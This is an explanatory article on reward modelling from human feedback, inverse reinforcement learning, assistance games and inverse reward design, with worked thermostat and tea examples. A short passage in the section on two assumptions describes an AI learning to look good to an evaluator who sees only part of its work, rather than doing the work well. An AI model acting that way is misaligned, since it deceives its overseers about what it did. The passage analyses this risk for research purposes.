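# Assistance games and value learning as alternatives to reward modelling from human feedback

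## What is a reward model, and how is it trained from human feedback?

Value learning is the branch of AI research that tries to infer what people want from evidence about them, and to build systems that act on the result. Its most widely used form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare outputs of an AI system, and developers fit a neural network called a reward model to those comparisons. They then train the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama 2 and Claude among the models whose developers used RLHF or a variant of it. A smaller line of research instead treats the person as an agent whose behaviour is evidence about their goals. Its best-known model is the assistance game, in which a human and an AI share one reward function that only the human knows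 at the start.

Both lines of work borrow their vocabulary from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error towards a numerical reward.

### States, actions and returns

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, introduces the basic terms with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The current temperature, say 65°F, is the state. Switching the heater on or off is the action. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Turning the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise is one policy, and flipping a coin is another. Training begins with a nearly random policy, and the temperature swings wildly. Over many attempts, the thermostat comes to favor the actions that led to more reward, and it ends up with a sensible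 policy.

What training maximises is the return, the total reward over a whole course of events. Often a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less:

G = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

Three comfortable readings in a row give a return of 3 without discounting, and 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 with γ = 0.9. Outcomes are partly random, so the best policy is the one with the highest expected return.

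A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The state therefore has to include everything relevant to predicting the next state. For example, if the radiator stays hot for ten minutes after it switches off, the state has to include the radiator's temperature as well as the room's.

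In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives an observation whose probability depends on the state, rather than the state itself. Suppose the thermostat's only sensor is in the hallway, but the resident cares about the bedroom. The thermostat has to rely on a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and update it with each reading. If the hallway sensor reads 70°F and the bedroom is equally likely to be at 70°F or 64°F, the expected reward is 0.5, although the actual reward is either 1 or 0. Lang and colleagues study the reverse case, in which the AI sees the full state and the human rating it sees only part.

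### From comparisons to a reward model

Nobody knows how to write down a reward for a tactful reply or a good summary, although a thermostat's reward takes only a line. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. People recognise success when they see it, but it is hard to define as a formula over the robot's sensor readings. Asking a person to score every attempt would not work either, because reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They instead collected a modest number of human judgements, trained a network to predict them, and used its predictions to score the rest.

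The first step is to collect comparisons. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The contractor marked one clip as better, called them equal or declined to compare them, usually within three to five seconds. People found comparisons easier to give than absolute scores in some of these domains, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning people's preferences.

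The second step is to fit the reward model, which requires an assumption about how a person's choice depends on what they want. The usual one is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(G(A) − G(B))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

G(A) and G(B) are the returns of the two courses of events. The function σ turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1, and β sets how reliably the person picks the one with the higher return. For example, a resident who cannot define comfort may still be able to compare two evenings. Evening A was comfortable for seven hours and evening B for five, so the returns differ by 2. With β = 1, the probability that the resident picks A is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. With β = 3 it rises above 0.99, and as β approaches zero it approaches 0.5. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

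Training replaces the unknown return with the network's own score r, usually with β set to 1, and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all the comparisons. The loss on a pair is 0.69 if the network scores both items equally, 0.13 if it scores the chosen item higher by 2, and 2.13 if it scores the rejected item higher by 2. Confident mistakes therefore affect the parameters most. According to Lambert, the reward model for a language model is normally itself a language model, with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and reply into a single number.

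The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change its output. This is harmless, because an added constant never changes which policy is best. Lang and colleagues restate a 2023 result by Skalse and colleagues: under two conditions, that people choose by this formula and that they see everything relevant, unlimited comparisons determine the return of every course of events up to one added constant. The function σ has an inverse, so if β is known to be 1, for example, a choice frequency of 0.88 implies a difference of 2, and all the differences together give the returns. This is the strongest theoretical argument for learning from comparisons, but it depends entirely on the two conditions.

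Real raters don't fit the formula exactly, partly because they sometimes press the wrong button however large the difference is. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the answer was random. This lowers the prediction for the two evenings from 0.88 to 0.84 and caps all predictions at 0.95.

The third step is to optimise the policy against the reward model with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Christiano and colleagues ran all three steps at once, so people kept comparing clips of new behaviour. This stopped the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model that older comparisons had not corrected. The method learned most of the standard tasks they tried, using between thirty minutes and five hours of human time per task and feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. It also taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which it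 is unclear how to write a reward by hand.

Language models simplify the setting. The prompt is the state, the entire reply is the action, and the episode usually ends there, so the return is just the reward model's score for that reply. Training also starts from a network that can already write, and developers do not want to lose that ability while chasing the score. They therefore maximise

E[r(x, y)] − λ·KL(π ‖ π_ref),

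where x is the prompt, y is the reply, and the KL divergence measures how far the new policy π has moved from the starting model π_ref. A larger λ keeps the two closer together. Lambert is blunt about why the penalty is there: the reward signal is at best a proxy for what people want, and optimisation that pushes too hard on a proxy goes wrong.

OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) set the standard recipe. According to Lambert, its developers first fine-tuned a model on about 10,000 examples of instructions with good answers, then fitted a reward model to comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and finally ran reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts.

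### Inferring goals from behaviour

Researchers were inferring rewards from people well before anyone collected ratings of chatbot replies. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which looks for good behaviour given a reward. For example, if a resident works the heater by hand for a week, turning it on at 67°F and off at 72°F, an observer can guess that the resident likes about 70°F. A machine can then pursue that goal in a house with a different heater, where copying the resident's switch-flipping would fail.

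The inference needs a human model, which is an assumed rule for how wants and beliefs produce behaviour. Perfect rationality is a poor choice because a single mistake would rule out the correct reward. The common substitute is Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to β times its value. Suppose a resident values a heater's high, low and off settings at 2, 1 and 0. With β = 1, the resident chooses them about 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. Mistakes become exponentially rarer as the value lost increases. With two options, the rule reduces to the comparison formula used in RLHF, so a reward model is already inferred from human choices, though these choices are judgements of somebody else's behaviour. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, draws the same parallel, saying that learning from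 preferences seeks the same hidden reward function as inverse reinforcement learning but uses comparisons instead of a human policy.

Christiano and colleagues pointed out that people can judge the behaviour of a robot with many joints and a very non-human shape even when they can't control it well enough to demonstrate the task. But any method of this kind relies on a model of how people behave, and errors in that model lead to errors in what it learns. A resident who never touches the heater may be content, or may not know how it works, and the two explanations imply different goals. Lang and colleagues say that Boltzmann rationality is false in practice, but they still assume it because they expect real human behaviour to cause problems at least as bad as the ones they derive.

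The main ideas appeared within about two decades, starting with Ng and Russell's work on inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. In 2014 Fern and colleagues modelled an assistant that has to work out a person's hidden goal while helping with it. In 2016 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the original name for the assistance game. Christiano and colleagues published their RLHF experiments in 2017. Researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019, and by the end of 2022, with InstructGPT and then ChatGPT, it had become the accepted way to turn a text predictor into an assistant.

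### What laboratories train on now

RLHF now shares its role with other training methods. In the November 2026 edition of the textbook, Lambert calls it "just one piece of post-training", the work that developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text. The biggest addition is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program scores the model's output by running code against tests or checking a mathematical answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making tasks verifiable wherever possible. A program gives the same score every time at almost no cost, while a learned reward model is an approximation with errors that the policy can exploit. The guide also acknowledges that no program can check open-ended helpfulness. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) similarly treats the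 two methods as complements, with human feedback still necessary for subjective tasks.

Even for those tasks, there are alternatives to a reward model fitted to human comparisons. One is AI feedback, in which a language model makes the comparisons, often guided by written principles. Another is direct preference optimisation, introduced in 2023, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model but keeps the same assumption about how people choose. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes training that combines verifiable rewards with the model's critiques of its own output against a rubric, a written list of criteria.

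DeepSeek, another Chinese laboratory, has publicly moved furthest away from preference reward models. According to Lambert, its R1 model of 2025 still used them in the last stage of training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company no longer uses conventional preference reward models. For tasks with no simple check, the network being trained also judges the outputs, reasoning about each one under a rubric, and DeepSeek needs only a small set of human annotations to support this.

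The American laboratories disclose less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes training aimed at the values in Claude's constitution, a document that sets out how the model should behave. It also confirms that the company pays crowd workers for "preference selection", but its section on training does not explain how Anthropic uses those selections. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning and written policies for the model to follow, but its short account of training does not specify where the rewards come from. For the earlier GPT-5.6, OpenAI listed material from users, human trainers and researchers among the training data. So some leading laboratories still use human preferences, but outsiders cannot tell how much. Lambert considers preference data so rich that it is hard to replace. DeepSeek's report is evidence that a laboratory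 can get by with much less of it, although people still write the rubrics and an AI judge can still be wrong about work that it cannot check.

### Two assumptions

The RLHF pipeline assumes, first, that evaluators can judge what they rate. In the comparison formula, a person's choice depends on G, the true return, as if the person had seen and understood everything that happened. That assumption was roughly reasonable for a two-second clip of a simulated robot, but it is much less so for an assistant that browses the web and runs software in the background while the user sees only a closing message. A resident who compares evenings by the hallway display will train the thermostat to heat the hallway. Similarly, an AI system may learn to look good to its evaluator instead of doing the work well.

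The pipeline also assumes that the human takes no part in the task. A resident at home can open a window, put on a jumper, or turn the dial by hand, each of which gives the thermostat evidence of what they want. When the resident's preference is uncertain, it might be better for the thermostat to request confirmation before heating the house all night. In standard RLHF, the person who supplies the comparisons has no role in the events being compared, and once training ends the policy has no explicit incentive to keep learning what its user wants. Christiano and colleagues recognised this restriction from the start, describing their method as a specific instance of CIRL in which the human may act only by stating preferences.

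## How does an assistance game work?

An assistance game lets the resident act alongside the AI instead of only comparing evenings afterwards. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard definition. On the podcast AXRP, Dylan Hadfield-Menell later described the paper's game, CIRL, as the simplest base case of an assistance game. It has one person, whose wishes stay the same and are the only thing hidden.

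### The definition

A CIRL game has seven parts:

- S, the set of states of the world, which both players can see
- A_H and A_R, the actions available to the human and to the AI
- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters θ, which fix what the human wants
- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the reward that both players receive
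- P₀(s₀, θ), a prior probability for each combination of starting state and reward parameters
- γ, the discount factor

The game begins with a random draw of s₀ and θ from P₀. The human sees θ and the AI does not, though both know the prior. At every step, both players see the state, choose their actions and see what the other did. The AI's policy takes only these states and actions as input. It cannot use the rewards, since a single reward might reveal θ. In the thermostat example, θ could be the resident's favourite temperature, and the prior could put most of its weight between 66°F and 72°F. When the resident turns the dial, they change the room's temperature and also give the AI evidence about θ.

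A pair of policies, π_H for the human and π_R for the AI, has one score, the joint expected return:

J(π_H, π_R) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …],

where Rₜ is the shared reward at step t. The average runs over θ as well as over chance events, so a pair scores well only if it works for the whole range of people that the prior allows. Economists study a similar relationship between employers and employees, but employees have desires of their own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues locate the whole problem in the difference in information: if designers could write down the correct reward, they could simply program it in.

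*Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes a simpler plan that alignment researchers had discussed, which was to infer a reward function from a huge database of human behaviour, such as the internet, and train an AI to maximise it. One flaw is that the AI would adopt the person's wants as its own. Hadfield-Menell's example on AXRP is a robot that watches someone's morning routine, then washes its own face and tries to drink coffee. In an assistance game, the robot makes the coffee while the person washes. *AssistanceZero* (2025) similarly contrasts assistance games with autocomplete tools, which predict or replace the user's actions when they should complement them.

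The other flaw, which is harder to fix, is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes people behave as if nobody were watching. This leaves no room for them to explain, demonstrate or answer questions. CHAI (2020), the Berkeley research centre where CIRL began, therefore makes the flow of information about preferences at runtime central to its approach, along with the absence of a fixed, known objective.

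### Best responses and the price of a question

Suppose that the human follows a fixed policy and the AI knows what it is. The AI then needs a best response, the π_R that maximises J for that particular π_H. Only one decision-maker is left, because the AI can treat the human as part of the environment, a part whose behaviour depends on θ. This makes the problem an ordinary single-agent POMDP. The hidden state is the pair (s, θ), and the human's actions serve as observations. After each one the AI updates its belief b by Bayes' rule:

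b′(θ) ∝ π_H(a_H | s, θ) · b(θ).

If people who like 72°F turn the dial up twice as often as people who like 68°F, one upward turn doubles the odds in favour of 72°F.

A smaller example shows what such an AI does with its uncertainty. The AI has to bring someone tea or coffee. The right drink pays +1, the wrong one pays −1, and asking costs c, for the nuisance. The AI assigns probability p to tea, where p is at least one half. Serving tea at once pays

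p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−1) = 2p − 1

on average. If the person always answers truthfully, asking first pays 1 − c. Asking is therefore better when c is below 2(1 − p), which is the loss of 2 from a wrong drink times the probability of serving one. At p = 0.8, serving tea immediately pays 0.6, and the question is worth asking at any cost below 0.4. At p = 0.99 the limit is 0.02. The designer never has to add a rule about when to ask. Asking is one more action, and it pays when the answer could change the drink.

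The result depends on the human policy. If the AI hears the answer correctly only 90% of the time, following it gives an expected reward of 0.8 − c, and the limit on c drops from 0.4 to 0.2. If it hears correctly 80% of the time, the answer is no more reliable than the AI's existing guess, so asking isn't worthwhile for any c above zero.

### Optimal policy pairs

Now suppose the person moves first by setting out either a teacup or a mug, and has no preference between them. If they choose at random, the AI learns nothing from the cup, and its best response is to bring tea, which earns 0.6 on average. But if the person sets out the teacup when they want tea and the mug when they want coffee, and the AI interprets the cups that way, they earn 1 every time without the AI asking a question. This policy pair is optimal because no other pair has a higher J.

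The random chooser and the AI that always brings tea are also best responses to each other. Neither can gain by changing alone, though they could do better by changing together. The opposite code, with the mug for tea, would work as well as the first. If the person uses one code and the AI uses the other, the person gets the wrong drink every time.

Finding an optimal pair looks far harder than finding a best response, because each policy has to suit the other. For cooperative games in general, where each player may have private observations, the problem is NEXP-complete, and general algorithms take doubly exponential time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that CIRL games are easier. In their proof, they use an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step, the coordinator picks the AI's action and gives the human a rule that covers every possible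 θ, such as "teacup if you want tea, mug if you want coffee". The human then takes the action that the rule gives for the actual θ.

The coordinator is a single decision-maker facing a hidden state (s, θ), so its problem is a POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states. Every policy pair in the game has a matching coordinator policy with the same return. This construction works because θ is the only thing the human knows that the AI doesn't. The construction also implies that some optimal policy pair depends only on the current state and the AI's belief about θ, so neither player has to remember the rest of the history.

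The problem remains difficult because the coordinator chooses among rules instead of single actions. With three human actions and ten possible values of θ, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules to consider at each step. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the human has full information. They also dropped the assumption that the human is perfectly rational.

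The coordinator's problem assumes that someone can program both the human and the AI, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "clearly infeasible in reality". The theory is more useful in practice if people already tend to behave in ways that help an AI learn, and if the AI can interpret that behaviour.

### Why an expert's demonstration can be a poor lesson

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the value of teaching with a two-step game about office supplies. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

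An expert who thinks only about their own turn makes two paperclips whenever θ is above 0.5. A robot that expects this and sees two paperclips concludes that θ is between 0.5 and 1. It has no further chance to learn, so its best policy is to act on the average, 0.75. It makes 90 paperclips, which it estimates are worth 67.5, rather than the mixture, which is worth 50.

Suppose θ is 0.51. The expert's two paperclips are worth 1.02 and the robot's 90 are worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, their own output is worth 1.00, but the robot infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on their own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

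The same arithmetic gives the human's full policy. Making two paperclips gives a total of 92θ, and making one of each gives 1 + 50 = 51. The human should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55, whereas the expert does so only at exactly 0.5. This proves that a human's best response to a robot that expects expert demonstrations may be to give a different kind. Averaged over all values of θ, the expected total in this game rises only from 69 to about 69.3, because the change affects only people who are nearly indifferent.

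The benefit was clearer in their experiment, a navigation task on a grid with simulated humans. The reward was a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features of the robot's location. In the first half of each run, the human steered the robot from the middle of the map while the robot inferred the reward with a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning. In the second half, the robot started from a random cell and acted on its estimate.

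The expert demonstrator went straight to the area with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned where the best spot was and little else. The teaching demonstrator instead chose the path that maximised

reward along the path − η · (feature mismatch)².

The mismatch is the distance between the path's features and those the robot would expect, on average, from someone with that θ. The weight η sets how much reward the demonstrator will sacrifice to be understood. In the paper's illustrated example, the teaching path visited both high-reward areas.

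The researchers tested each condition on 500 random sets of reward parameters. Teaching led to lower regret (the reward lost compared with a robot that knows θ) and more accurate estimates of the reward, even though the robot still interpreted every path as an attempt to collect reward. In a follow-up, the researchers varied how close to optimal the robot expected the human to be, and regret was lowest at intermediate settings. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a path, while one that expects perfection can't distinguish between the many reward functions for which that path is best.

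Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to adapt their demonstrations to help the robot learn quickly. A robot built on the assumption that users simply perform the task as well as they can would then have a wrong model of its most experienced users.

### Teaching and interpreting

In the grid experiment, only the human adapted. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates et al., 2017) lets the robot adapt too. The human is pedagogic, choosing actions partly for what the robot will learn from them, and the robot is pragmatic, interpreting those actions with that in mind. People do the same in conversation. For example, someone who hears "I ate some of the cake" assumes there is cake left, because otherwise the speaker would have said "all".

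The human model is a version of Boltzmann rationality:

π_H(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ)).

Here Q is the return that the pair can expect from this point on, given b, the robot's current belief about θ. An action that corrects a mistaken belief has a higher Q because the robot will be more helpful afterwards, so the human is more likely to choose it, even without a separate goal of teaching.

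The definition is circular, because Q depends on how the robot will interpret the action and the right interpretation depends on Q. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the last step, finding a human policy and an interpretation at each step that are consistent with each other. They also assume that the human sees the robot's move before responding and can tell roughly what the robot believes.

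The method was tested in a simulated kitchen called ChefWorld. In one scenario, the person wants soup, but the robot believes they want salad. On the second turn, the person waits. A robot that uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person is acting as if the robot already knew the recipe, and it fails to identify the soup. The pragmatic robot infers soup because a person who wanted salad would have added spinach on that turn. The person takes the same actions with both robots, but only the pragmatic robot completes the meal.

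With four possible recipes and a robot that started with no idea which one the person wanted, the pairs cooked the right meal this often:

| Simulated human | Expert human, literal robot | Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Very noisy (β = 1) | 24% | 29% |
| Less noisy (β = 2.5) | 38% | 70% |
| Fairly reliable (β = 5) | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

A fairly reliable human who teaches does much better than a flawless one who doesn't. But the simulated teacher followed exactly the rule that the pragmatic robot assumed, so these figures show what is possible when the robot's model of the human is correct, not how well it would do with an actual cook.

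The cup problem also arises here, because several conventions may be equally good. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who can press a red or a blue button to request a red or a blue object. Matching the colours feels natural, but the reverse is equally consistent. People tend to settle on the obvious convention, but which one is obvious can't be derived from the mathematics. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), shows that when a person's actions serve purely as a code, the loss from the robot decoding them wrongly can be arbitrarily large.

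The two players can learn a convention over many rounds. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gives the first provably efficient algorithms for repeated assistance games and measures their success against the best pair of policies in hindsight.

All of this assumes that the human knows θ. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) instead studies a person who is still learning which of several options they prefer, like a new customer with a menu. In simulations, a robot with the correct model of how the person learns improved the results of all four kinds of imperfect learner. A robot that wrongly modelled the learner as someone with settled preferences and occasional slips could leave them worse off than no help at all, because its model ignores that early choices are partly experiments.

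### One policy that both learns and acts

Teaching makes the human's side of the game more informative. Rohin Shah and colleagues focused on the AI's side in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), and Shah explained their argument on the podcast TalkRL. In what they call reward learning, one module interacts with the person and estimates the reward, possibly with probabilities attached. A separate module then acts to maximise the expected reward under that estimate. In assistance, a single policy does both jobs, and it learns about θ only because knowing θ will help it act better later.

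Shah's first example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so an assistive robot can make the crust, ask Alice about the filling when she gets home, and then finish the pie. This plan depends on an answer the robot expects to get later. A reward learner has to finish asking questions before it acts, so it can either guess the filling now or wait for Alice to return before starting the pie.

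An agent with a single policy can also limit itself to questions that matter. A household robot whose only task is to learn θ might reasonably ask when Alice likes to eat dinner, but it might also ask what colour she would paint her house and where she would hide if aliens arrived from Mars, since all her answers would be informative about θ. To recognise that the last question is pointless, the robot has to consider what it is likely to do in future, which in reward learning is the other module's job. An assistive robot can consider this itself and leave the question about aliens until a landing looks likely. Similarly, in the tea example, if there is only one chance in a thousand that anyone will want a drink, the maximum value of asking falls from 0.4 to 0.0004.

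The AI can also learn from actions that nobody meant as feedback. Shah describes a robot that is loading the dishwasher when Alice starts to collect ingredients for a pie. It infers what she is doing and fetches the mixing bowl and the egg beater. The robot helps with the pie she is making now, whereas a reward learner could watch her bake this one and help with the next. Shah also notes in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World* that a room people have been living in already reflects their preferences, so a robot can form its prior before it sees anyone act. An unbroken vase in a busy room, for instance, suggests that people have taken care not to knock it over.

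Shah and colleagues considered a commonly suggested variant in which a reward learner alternates between learning and acting, for example in blocks of ten steps. They argue that it fails because the two modules still don't share information. The module that acts cannot plan around an answer that the other will receive later, and the module that asks questions has no information about which answers the plan needs.

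The argument is about how a finished system should behave, which Shah separates from the question of how to train it. Developers could use human feedback to train either a system that asks sensible questions and plans around the answers, or one that settles on a goal and pursues it. The pie example therefore counts against systems that stop learning what their users want once they begin to act, not against human feedback as a training method.

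Shah concedes that the approach takes a lot of computation. An optimal assistant has to keep a probability for every reward function Alice might have and update all of them whenever she does something, which is intractable for any large set. Treating the game as a POMDP doesn't remove the difficulty, since POMDPs are intractable for much the same reason. The paper also assumes optimal agents throughout. It addresses whether optimal behaviour in the game is what people would want, not how to build a system that behaves that way. On TalkRL, Shah still endorsed the conclusion but did not plan to work further on the mathematics, and thought designing algorithms to solve the game directly was a less valuable use of time.

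Hadfield-Menell was similarly restrained on the AXRP podcast, calling assistance games "first and foremost" an analytical tool. He expected systems based on them to have near-term benefits, such as recommendation systems that pursue richer goals than clicks. But he did not think that building the AI systems of the time as solutions to assistance games would meaningfully reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe, because an AI capable of causing one would have to track its uncertainty about human goals far better than the inference methods available then allowed.

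## In what sense is learning from human feedback a special case?

Lang and colleagues describe RLHF as a special case of reward-rational choice, which treats any human behaviour as evidence about reward. They say RLHF can also be seen as a special case of the assistance game. Reward-rational choice covers only how an AI should interpret what people do, while the assistance game also covers how the AI acts on that interpretation and how the person can respond.

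### Behaviour as a choice between options

By 2020 researchers had separate methods for learning from demonstrations, from comparisons, from pushes on a robot's arm and from several other kinds of behaviour. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed one recipe for all of them. It has two ingredients:

- C, the set of options that the person chose from, whether or not anyone listed them
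- ψ, the grounding function, which maps each option to a course of events, or to a probability distribution over courses of events

The grounding function is necessary because a reward function scores sequences of events, and much of the guidance people give a robot doesn't take that form. For example, a reward function can't score the sentence "Do not go over the water", but it can score the routes that comply with it.

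The framework then assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational about these outcomes:

P(c | θ) ∝ exp(β · expected return of ψ(c) under θ).

Dividing this expression by its sum over every option in C gives a probability. Jeon and colleagues justify the rule by considering a person who settles for choices that fall short of the best by some average amount. The rule has the highest entropy of all those consistent with that amount, so it assumes the least about the person's choices. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller β.

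RLHF is the simplest case. The options are the two courses of events on the screen, A and B, and each option maps to itself. The rule gives

P(A | θ) = exp(βG(A)) / [exp(βG(A)) + exp(βG(B))].

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(βG(A)) gives 1/(1 + exp(−β(G(A) − G(B)))), which is σ(β(G(A) − G(B))), the comparison formula used to fit reward models.

### One update

Suppose a thermostat considers two hypotheses equally likely: the resident cares mainly about warmth, or mainly about the heating bill. The resident compares a warm, expensive evening with a cool, cheap one and picks the warm one. Its return is higher by 2 if warmth is what matters and lower by 1 if the bill is. With β = 1, the probability of this choice is σ(2) = 0.88 under the first hypothesis and σ(−1) = 0.27 under the second. Bayes' rule gives

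P(warmth | choice) = (0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.27) ≈ 0.77.

A second choice with the same differences raises this to 0.91. The thermostat can also combine a comparison with a demonstration or a press of the off switch by multiplying their likelihoods, as long as each piece of evidence is independent of the others once θ is fixed.

RLHF normally skips this calculation. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the same likelihood, so training fits the single reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. Given only these two hypotheses, it would select warmth after the first comparison and discard the 23% probability of the other hypothesis. Methods for learning rewards tend to take shortcuts like this one because exact Bayesian inference is often intractable.

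### Other evidence, same formula

The rest of the work is in choosing C and ψ. Jeon and colleagues did this for a range of behaviours, including these:

| What the person does | Options | What each option maps to |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two outcomes | The two outcomes | Itself |
| Demonstrates a task | Every course of events they could have demonstrated | Itself |
| Pushes a robot's arm | Every push they could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
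| Presses an off switch | Pressing it, or doing nothing | The robot staying where it is from then on, or carrying on |
| Leaves a room in some state | Every state the room could be in | The past behaviour that would have led to that state |
| Writes a reward function | Every reward function they could have written | The behaviour it produces in the training environment |

A demonstration usually provides more information than a comparison because the person chooses it from many more alternatives. In the paper's example, a robot has to cross a room with a rug. If both paths in a comparison reach the goal, the person's choice can show how they feel about the rug but nothing about the goal. A demonstration is informative about both, since the person could have taken a path that never reached the goal.

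Using the off switch can be treated as a comparison between two outcomes, one of which never happened. A resident who turns the heater off at ten has chosen an evening in which the heating stopped at ten over a night of continuous heating. The thermostat should therefore stop for tonight and also lower its estimate of how much the resident values all-night heating in general. The formula also treats doing nothing as informative, so a resident who leaves the heater running is taken to approve of the plan, which is a poor inference if they were asleep.

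Some kinds of feedback fit the reward-rational framework only after reinterpretation. Experiments have found that people praise or criticise a robot relative to what they expected of it. Jeon and colleagues therefore map praise to what the robot did and criticism to what the person expected it to do, rather than treating them as rewards of +1 and −1. Learning from clues left in a room, such as an unbroken vase, required a change to the mathematics. The original method added up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have produced the room, whereas the reward-rational version averages the rewards of those pasts and then applies the exponential. This generally gives a different answer, so the framework includes only a method similar to the original.

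Putting all kinds of feedback on one scale lets a robot choose which kind to request. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations were the most informative while the robot knew little, and comparisons became better later, for fine-tuning. InstructGPT's developers also used demonstrations first and comparisons second, but they trained the policy directly on the demonstrations and inferred a reward only from the comparisons. The person's choice of feedback is also evidence. Someone who hits the off switch when they could have nudged the robot's arm probably thinks a nudge wouldn't have been enough.

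### A written reward as evidence

The last row of the table is the least intuitive, since a reward function looks like a definition of what the designer wants. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argued that a robot should treat the reward function as one more observation about what the designer wants. In their example, Alice writes a reward for a robot that will drive over grass and dirt. She rewards reaching the target quickly and discourages driving on grass. She doesn't think about lava, because she doesn't expect the robot to meet any. A robot that takes her reward literally will drive straight through lava, because the reward doesn't penalize it.

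Inverse reward design assumes that Alice is good, though not perfect, at writing rewards that work in the environment she had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · expected true return, in training, of a robot that follows the written reward).

Suppose the robot starts with even odds that a square of lava is worth 0 or −10. The training maps contain no lava, so the robot would not have entered any there, whatever reward function Alice had written. The reward function she did write is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the odds stay even. The robot values a lava square at −5 on average and at −10 in the worst case. If it plans cautiously, it takes the detour. It has no such doubt about grass, because the training maps had plenty of grass and a badly chosen penalty would have shown up there.

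In Lavaland, a simulated grid world, this method combined with risk-averse planning did substantially better than following the written reward literally. It also avoided lava when the designer had built no lava detector and the robot had to work from raw sensor features. In another test, some squares matched grass on one sensor and the target on another. The robot that followed the reward literally drove to those squares, while the risk-averse robot went to a target that matched on both sensors.

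The exact calculation takes a lot of computation because it requires working out how the robot would behave under every reward that Alice could have written. One of the paper's approximations is to find the behaviour that the reward she wrote produces in training, pretend that she demonstrated it β times, and run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. A written reward then carries about as much information as some demonstrations in the training environment. Standard RLHF treats its reward model much more literally. It trains the policy to maximise the fitted score and keeps the policy near familiar outputs with a KL penalty, rather than with an estimate of where the score is unreliable.

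### RLHF written as a game

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) shows how to write RLHF as an assistance game in which each player sees only observations of the state. The AI acts out sequences of events, which the human sees in pairs. The human's only action is to pick one from each pair. The AI estimates the reward from these picks and ends with a policy that maximises the estimate.

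This version of the game settles several things that the general definition leaves open:

| | General assistance game | Standard RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| When feedback comes | At any step, including while the AI is working | During training |
| What the human may do | Anything the environment allows, including part of the task | Pick one of two |
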